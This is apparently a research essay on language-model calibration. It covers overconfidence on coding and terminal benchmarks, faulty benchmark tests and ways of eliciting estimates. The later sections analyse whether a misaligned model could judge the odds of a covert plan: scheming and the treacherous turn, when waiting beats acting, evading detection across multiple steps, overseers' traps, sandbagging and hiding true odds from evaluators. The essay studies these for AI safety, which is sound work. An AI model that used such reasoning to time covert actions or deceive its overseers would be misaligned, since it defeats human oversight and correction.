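The hard-easy effect is psychologists' name for the tendency to be more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones. Michael and colleagues trace it to experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977, and found it in language models too. The models they tested were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

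Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random errors in estimates can produce part of this effect without any general bias toward optimism. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, but mistakes one kind of task for the other a quarter of the time. If it states the chance of success for the kind of task it thinks it faces, its estimates average 45% on the hard tasks, which is 15 points too high, and 75% on the easy ones, which is 15 points too low. Over all tasks, its estimates average 60%, which matches its actual success rate.

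Grouping the same estimates by the probability the agent stated makes its high estimates look overconfident, because only 75% of the tasks it gave a 90% chance of success actually succeed. This happens even though the agent underestimates its chances on the easy tasks on average.

A researcher who tested this agent only on hard tasks would find a 15-point gap. SWE-bench Pro and the terminal benchmarks are designed to be hard, so noise could explain some of the overconfidence in the table.

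The terminal results give a rough limit on how much. Suppose noise pulls a model's estimates toward a typical success rate m. If its actual success rate is s, then

gap = k(m − s),

where k is the share of any change in success that the estimates miss. GLM-5.2's gap grew by about 2 points when its success rate fell by 10.5, so k is about 0.19. The typical rate can't be more than 100%, which is 27 points above the model's success rate on the easier tasks. Noise of this kind can therefore explain at most about 5 of its 13 points of overconfidence there. The same calculation gives about 4 of 22 points for Tmax-9B and 9 of 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. These limits are approximate, because the published gaps are whole numbers and the noise may differ between benchmarks, but most of the overconfidence seems to need another explanation.

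Psychologists have also disagreed about how much of people's overconfidence is due to noise. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), for example, is a critique of the 1994 article.

Noise in judging difficulty is a particularly weak explanation when the question makes the difficulty plain. LifeEval's questions about age at death state the margin of error allowed, yet Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 10 points for each 10-point increase in difficulty, as it would if the model's confidence didn't change with difficulty at all. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by only 0.5 points. Whether a model is a reasoning model doesn't fully explain these results, because the rise was 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues didn't count as a reasoning model, and 3.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4, which they did.

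On most tasks, a model has to judge the difficulty for itself. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, models recognized the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other problems were barely related to their success. Adding a red herring to a problem hurt performance most when the model had rated the problem as easy.

### Faulty tests in the coding benchmarks

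Some of the measured overconfidence may come from benchmark errors that the researchers couldn't have known about. After both coding studies appeared, OpenAI published audits of the benchmarks they used.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task's description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

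OpenAI also found that every model it checked had seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in training. Such exposure can raise success rates and make overconfidence look smaller, whereas tests that reject correct work make it look larger. It isn't clear which error affected Barkan and colleagues' results more.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's automated review, checked by a researcher, flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers flagged 34.1%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

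If no solution could pass 30 of the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes would all have come from the other 70, a success rate of 50%. If its average estimate on those 70 was also 73%, as it was on all 100, that estimate would be 23 points too high, not 38. The next table shows this calculation for all three models with 0, 15 or 30 such tasks.

| Estimate of a finished patch | None | 15 tasks | 30 tasks |
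|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +38 | +32 | +23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs | +26 | +20 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +34 | +29 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, looking for bugs | +20 | +15 | +8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +55 | +51 | +46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, looking for bugs | +40 | +36 | +31 |

The last column is an illustration, not a corrected result, because models can pass some of the broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, no model could pass more than 70%.

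Some broken tests accept incomplete work. The automated review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Suppose the tests for 9 of the 30 broken tasks accept incomplete patches, and the tests for the other 21 reject every patch. If GPT-5.2-Codex passed all 9 with incomplete patches, it solved 26 of the 70 sound tasks, or 37%. Its gap would then be 36 points, close to the original 38.

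Models can also pass tests by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain a few more or fewer than 30 broken ones.

Faulty tests have less effect on discrimination. If the tests for 30 tasks rejected every solution, and the judging agent rated the patches for those tasks much like the others, removing the tasks would raise GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC for finished patches only from 0.58 to about 0.60. Its ratings would still do a poor job of separating patches that failed from those that passed.

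### How researchers ask for the estimate

The studies also asked for estimates in different ways.

| Study | Who gives the estimate | What the prompt adds | Reasoning before the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, Python tasks | The model, in a separate conversation | A warning that failure could be very costly | No |
| Barkan and colleagues, long coding tasks | The agent doing the work, in the same conversation | A statement that only the accuracy of its estimates counts | In some models |
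| Kaddour and colleagues | A fresh agent built on the same model | In one version, an instruction to find bugs first | Yes, while reading the code |
| *Blind Spots* | The model, from the task description alone | Nothing | The reply contains only a number |

Wording can change the result greatly. Xu and colleagues tried several methods on the same expert physics questions. The table shows each model's expected calibration error in percentage points.

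| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and state confidence | 47.0 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| Give several guesses with a probability for each | 26.4 | 19.5 | 44.3 |
| Answer three times and combine the confidence | 56.4 | 62.3 | 45.9 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the score | 45.6 | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Estimate the score without answering | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.1 |

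Claude 3 Sonnet's error ranged from 17 to 65 points depending on how it was asked, although its accuracy stayed between 24% and 32%. No method that required answers worked consistently well. Asking for several guesses helped Llama and Claude but not GPT-4o. Two studies that use different methods of asking can therefore report very different overconfidence for the same model.

The scale probably matters much less, because all the coding and terminal studies used either percentages or numbers from 0 to 1. Models tend to round their estimates. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the estimates from non-reasoning models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. But rounding to the nearest 5% changes an estimate by at most 2.5 points. Averaging five estimates per task, as *Blind Spots* did, doesn't change the expected gap either, though it can improve the Brier score by reducing noise.

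The effect of using a fresh agent as the judge is harder to isolate. During long coding tasks, fresh judges became less confident while Claude Sonnet agents rating their own work became more confident, but the instructions and tasks also differed.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces overconfidence. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than other models in LifeEval, but not on Barkan and colleagues' long coding tasks. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

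A model may also lack information about the tools it will use. *Blind Spots* tested models with several harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and see the results. On the easier terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 43% of the time with one harness and 25% with another. The model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. Its estimates averaged 80%, which would be 37 points too high with the first harness and 55 with the second.

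### Gaps that remain after the corrections

Even if no solution could pass 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, all three models would still have overestimated their finished patches by at least 22 points when asked the ordinary question. Telling the judge to look for bugs would reduce the gap to 11 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 70 sound tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so those two gaps could be due to chance, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 31 points could not. OpenAI's audits don't cover the terminal tasks, where every model was also overconfident.

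Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table's two studies that was underconfident. After three quarters of the steps, its judging agent's estimates were 10 points too low on average, and they would be 22 points too low if 30 of the tasks rejected every submission. The other clear cases of underconfidence come from short questions. Claude Sonnet underestimated its trivia scores, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average chance of 49.8% in LifeEval when the true figure was 54.0%. But no model in the coding and terminal studies underestimated its average chance of success before starting work.

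## Whether a misaligned model could judge the odds of a covert plan

A misaligned model that overestimated a covert plan's chances of success might act too early and get caught. The best-known arguments about misaligned AI assume that it would instead recognize that its odds were poor and wait for better ones.

### The argument for waiting

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his story, developers have seen AI systems become safer as they become smarter. They test a new system in a closed environment, find that it behaves well, and release it. But they learn little from the test, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would behave the same way.

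Carlsmith (2023) develops the argument in more detail in *Scheming AIs*, where he defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer if the model is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than people, and aware of its own situation.

Carlsmith suggests that schemers might avoid all misbehavior until they were extremely confident of escaping detection. If people caught one inserting a security flaw into code, for example, they could show the case to others as a warning and study how the model came to scheme. He thinks that roughly human-level schemers might find it hard to become that confident while people were trying to trick them into revealing themselves.

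A misaligned model whose covert plan is unlikely to succeed will hold off only if getting caught would leave it worse off, if waiting is likely to improve its chances, and if it can tell that its chances are poor.

Discovery might not do a misaligned model much harm. Bostrom points out that an AI could be indifferent to its own shutdown if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose in a way that led them to trust the next system more. A failed attempt is also less of a risk to a model if its overseers might take it for an honest mistake. If the model loses three times as much from a failure as it gains from a success, it needs a 75% chance of success to break even. If overseers recognize only a third of failures as covert attempts, and the model loses nothing from the rest, it needs only a 50% chance.

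Waiting might not improve the odds, because further training could change the model's goals before a better opportunity came. Suppose success is worth 1 to the model, and getting caught and losing its goals are both worth 0. Acting now is worth p₁, its chance of success today. Waiting is worth s × p₂, where s is the chance that its goals survive until a later opportunity and p₂ is its chance of success then. If p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.4 and s is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.20 and acting now is worth 0.05. If s is only 0.1, waiting is worth 0.04, so acting now is better, even if the model correctly estimates that it will probably fail.

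Even a very ambitious model would have reason to wait. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make about a dozen before its developers caught and retrained it. If a takeover would let it make 10⁷⁰, it would rather keep pretending to be aligned, even with a very small chance of ever taking over. But it would still do best to act when that chance was highest. A model that wanted only one paperclip could make it at once and would have little reason to scheme.

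Overconfidence could keep a misaligned model from recognizing that a covert plan is likely to fail. Carlsmith notes that analyses of AI alignment often assume that AIs have highly accurate beliefs and follow rational strategies. He considers an exception, in which training gives a model false beliefs about whether scheming will work because those beliefs improve its performance in training. Current models overestimate their chances even on coding tasks, where nobody is trying to stop them, which is a more ordinary reason to doubt that a model would judge its odds accurately.

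### Four combinations of bias and discrimination

Overestimating the odds of success affects a covert plan differently from being bad at telling which plans would work. Suppose a model has 100 possible plans, 30 of which would work, and it would again lose three times as much from a failure as it would gain from a success. It should attempt only plans with at least a 75% chance of success.

A model with good discrimination might sort the plans into 20 with a 90% chance of success, 20 with a 50% chance and 60 with about a 3% chance. A model with no discrimination gives every plan the same chance, which is 30% if its estimate is accurate. The table shows how many plans each model approves, first with accurate estimates and then with every estimate raised by 50 percentage points, capped at 100%.

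| | Accurate odds | Inflated odds |
|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination | Approves 20 plans, of which 18 would work (90%) | Approves 40 plans, of which 28 would work (70%) |
| No discrimination | Approves none and waits | Approves all 100, of which 30 would work (30%) |

If discovery would permanently end the model's opportunities, only its first attempt matters. The percentages are the probability that this attempt succeeds, assuming the model picks at random from the plans it approves.

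A misaligned model is most dangerous when it acts if it can tell which plans are more likely to work and estimates their odds accurately. Such a model waits for a good opportunity and then usually succeeds. If it overestimates its odds, it also approves plans with a 50% chance of success, so it tends to act sooner and fail more often.

A model that can't tell which of its covert plans would work, but correctly estimates that 30% of them would, gives every plan a 30% chance and keeps waiting for better odds. If it overestimates its chances instead, it approves every plan and mostly fails. The agents that estimated their chances on SWE-bench Pro were closest to this overconfident model.

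Better calibration can therefore make a misaligned model either safer or more dangerous. Recalibration moves a model from the right column of the table to the left, but not up a row. A model with no discrimination would stop acting, while a model with good discrimination would act less often but succeed in a larger share of its attempts. In both cases, overseers would see fewer failed attempts and so have fewer warnings that the model was misaligned.

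### When few plans would work

If overseers are competent, far fewer than 30 plans in 100 will work. Suppose only 1 in 100 would, and the model approves 60% of the workable plans and 20% of the rest. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 would work, and the model approves 60 of those. It also approves 1,980 of the 9,900 that would fail. Bayes' rule gives the share of approved plans that would work:

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 60/2,040 ≈ 2.9%

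A misaligned model that trusted its own approval of a covert plan would act on it and fail about 97% of the time. If the model knew its failure rate was that high, it would wait.

The model's judgment is informative, since the plans it approves are almost three times as likely to succeed as plans overall. Treated as an estimate with only two values, it has an AUROC of 0.70, which is higher than any of the judging agents achieved on SWE-bench Pro. But unworkable plans are so common that the model approves 33 of them for every workable one. If it still approved 60% of the workable plans, it could approve only about 1 in 165 unworkable plans for half of its approved plans to work, and only about 1 in 1,500 for 90% of them to work.

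The next table keeps the model's judgment the same and changes how many plans would work.

| Plans that would work | Approved plans that would work |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 75% |

A model can therefore become much more dangerous without getting any better at judging plans. If its other abilities improve or security gets worse, more of its plans will work, and the same imperfect judgment will be right more often. Security also affects whether a model plans at all, which Carlsmith compares to how a prison's security affects whether prisoners plan an escape.

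Overseers can lower the share of covert plans that would work by setting traps, fake opportunities that look real. If there are nine traps for every real opportunity, a model that can't tell them apart has only a 10% chance of picking a real one. Traps would catch an overconfident model and deter a well-calibrated one. Carlsmith expects very sophisticated models to be difficult to trap, but thinks traps might catch weaker schemers and would force others to spend effort checking whether opportunities are real.

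### Plans with many steps

A covert plan may involve many steps, any of which could expose it. If a model believes that each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of going undetected, it will estimate about a 60% chance of completing them all undetected (0.95¹⁰). If the chance for each step is really 85%, the overall chance is about 20% (0.85¹⁰).

A ten-step plan has a 90% chance of success only if each step is about 99% safe. A model would have trouble learning from experience whether a step was that safe. It would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk of failure was below 1%, and it can't practice that way if the first failure ends the plan.

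Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether anyone reads a particular log, a model that gets past the first step will probably get past the rest. If each step has an 85% chance of success, the whole plan could then have almost the same chance. A model that multiplied its ten estimates of 95% would get about 60%, so it would be underconfident about the plan despite overrating every step. Overseers can reduce this dependence by using several kinds of checks that don't all fail together.

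### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A model tends to overrate the plan it chooses, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the estimated value of a chosen option can be substantially higher than its true value.

In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten such options, the highest would average about 1.5, and with 100, about 2.5. A model that searches through more plans can therefore find one that looks better even if none of them is.

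The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best-looking option is then more often the best. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced several numbers that a simulation error had made too small. For example, the original article gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for a separation of 1.

| Separation between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
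|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A separation of 1 means the true values are as far apart as a typical error. A model that can barely tell good plans from bad ones is near the top of the table, where the expected disappointment is greatest.

A model that waits for a promising plan can also end up choosing one it has misjudged. Suppose every plan a model considers would fail, and it has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for safe. If its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one bad plan by the time it has considered 100. Similarly, if many copies of a model ran at once and each judged its own opportunities, the first to act would often be one that had made an unusually large error, and its failure could alert overseers to the rest.

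*The optimizer's curse* proposes adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. This would move each estimate toward the usual success rate for plans of that kind, and would move the least reliable estimates the furthest. If the adjusted estimates were calibrated at every level, the best-looking plan would no longer do worse than estimated on average. But the right adjustment requires knowing how often such plans succeed and how large the model's errors tend to be, and an overconfident model is likely to misjudge the size of its errors.

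### What weak self-knowledge means for current risk

Barkan and colleagues conclude that current models' limited awareness of their abilities reduces the present risk from several kinds of misalignment, in which models acquire resources or get around human oversight and failure can have serious consequences. The same reasoning applies to misuse. If someone tells an agent to carry out a cyberattack, a failed action can lead to detection, so the agent is more useful to the attacker if it can predict its failures. The researchers also modelled several such scenarios and found that even weak self-knowledge can noticeably affect the risk.

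Overconfidence could also expose a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a test, known as sandbagging. To hit a target score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it wants to get 60 of 100 questions right, so it tries to answer 60 that it expects to get right and fails the other 40 on purpose. If it gets only 45 of the 60 right, it scores 15 points lower than it intended. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their target by enough that evaluators would probably notice.

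They warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models and recommend continued testing. The contract experiment and the results of calibration training both give this warning some support. Discrimination has improved less consistently, and a model needs it to pick out the few plans that would work. The schemers Carlsmith worries about are also more capable than people, so tests of current models may provide little evidence about them.

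A model may make many attempts even when each is unlikely to succeed. In the example with 100 plans, inflated odds made both models more willing to act. Weak self-knowledge therefore offers some protection against plans that do harm only if every part succeeds, but much less against plans that can do damage even when they fail.

Barkan and colleagues did not use any tasks that required a model to hide something. They suggest having models estimate their chances of success before they take tests from AI control research, in which models try to get past monitors. The results would show more directly whether a model can recognize a workable opportunity.

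### Correcting for known overconfidence

A misaligned model might know that it is overconfident. Later models may train on published research about the problem, and a model that learned from this research could lower its estimate of a covert plan's chances before deciding whether to act.

But this correction would make the model more patient without making it better at choosing plans. In the example where 1 plan in 100 would work, a model that learned how rarely its approved plans succeed would give them about a 3% chance of success and wait. The correction would make its attempts more successful only if it were already good at telling which plans would work.

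The model would also need to correct for its overconfidence by the right amount, and no study has measured how overconfident models are about covert plans. A model that corrected too little would still act too readily, while one that corrected too much would miss opportunities that would have worked.

### Caution about acting

A cautious model might avoid bad plans even if it overestimated their chances of success. All the models in the contract experiment were risk averse, and Carlsmith thinks that schemers might be very wary of getting caught. Suppose a model overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points but won't act unless it thinks a plan has at least a 95% chance of success. It will attempt only plans with a true chance of at least 65%. That is cautious enough if the loss from failure is less than about twice the gain from success. If the loss is nine times the gain, the model needs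 a true chance of at least 90%, so its threshold is too low.

Caution helps much less when a model gives almost every task the same high chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro would have attempted nearly every SWE-bench Pro task even with a confidence threshold of 95%, though it failed most of them.

It is also unclear whether current models become more cautious when more is at stake. The contract experiment kept the penalty fixed, so it did not test this, and the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested hardly responded to larger penalties. A model that was careful when it could lose a dollar might be no more careful when failure meant shutdown. But a model with goals of its own might give much more weight to shutdown than to points in a test.

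### Predicting what overseers will notice

Whether overseers discover a covert plan depends on their vigilance as well as the model's skill, and coding tests don't measure how well a model predicts what people will notice. A model might judge its overseers better than it judges itself, since AI systems can already forecast many public events well. But it may have much less information about its overseers, who can keep their methods secret and change them.

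A model that misjudged its own skill would usually misjudge a covert plan's chance of success, even if it understood its overseers perfectly. Suppose it has a 50% chance of carrying out the plan without a mistake and, if it does, a 60% chance of going unnoticed. The plan then has a 30% chance of success. If the model puts its chance of avoiding mistakes at 80% but judges its overseers correctly, it will estimate 48%. It would arrive at 30% only if it also underestimated its chance of going unnoticed, putting it at 37.5%.

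Overconfidence on coding tasks is a reason to doubt a model's estimate of whether a covert plan that involves writing code would succeed. Accurate estimates on coding tasks would be weaker evidence that the model was right about the plan, because it could still misjudge its overseers.

### Odds that a model keeps to itself

A model might act on different odds from the ones it states. Carlsmith warns that schemers may hide the full extent of their abilities from evaluators, and a misaligned model that knew its true odds could hide that knowledge by claiming higher ones. Overseers would then be falsely reassured that the model was too overconfident to judge a covert plan's chances.

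In the contract experiment, however, the models' choices closely followed their stated odds, and they accepted many contracts that they went on to fail, so their overconfidence affected their actions as well as their statements. This evidence is weaker for a model that is deliberately hiding its abilities, which could also accept bad contracts on purpose.

Training might make such pretense harder to keep up. Carlsmith argues that a model will struggle to hide an ability when people know the right answer, because training can directly encourage that answer. Developers can similarly score a model's stated odds against the results. But Carlsmith is less confident that his argument holds for reinforcement learning, the usual way of training models to state accurate odds. A model could also fail tasks on purpose to make its low stated odds look accurate.

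Researchers could look for hidden self-knowledge in a model's activations. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, activations predicted success on factual questions better than stated confidence did. If activations also predicted success on long coding tasks better than a model's stated estimates, overseers would have less reason to rely on its apparent overconfidence. That result wouldn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because the model might not be using that information.
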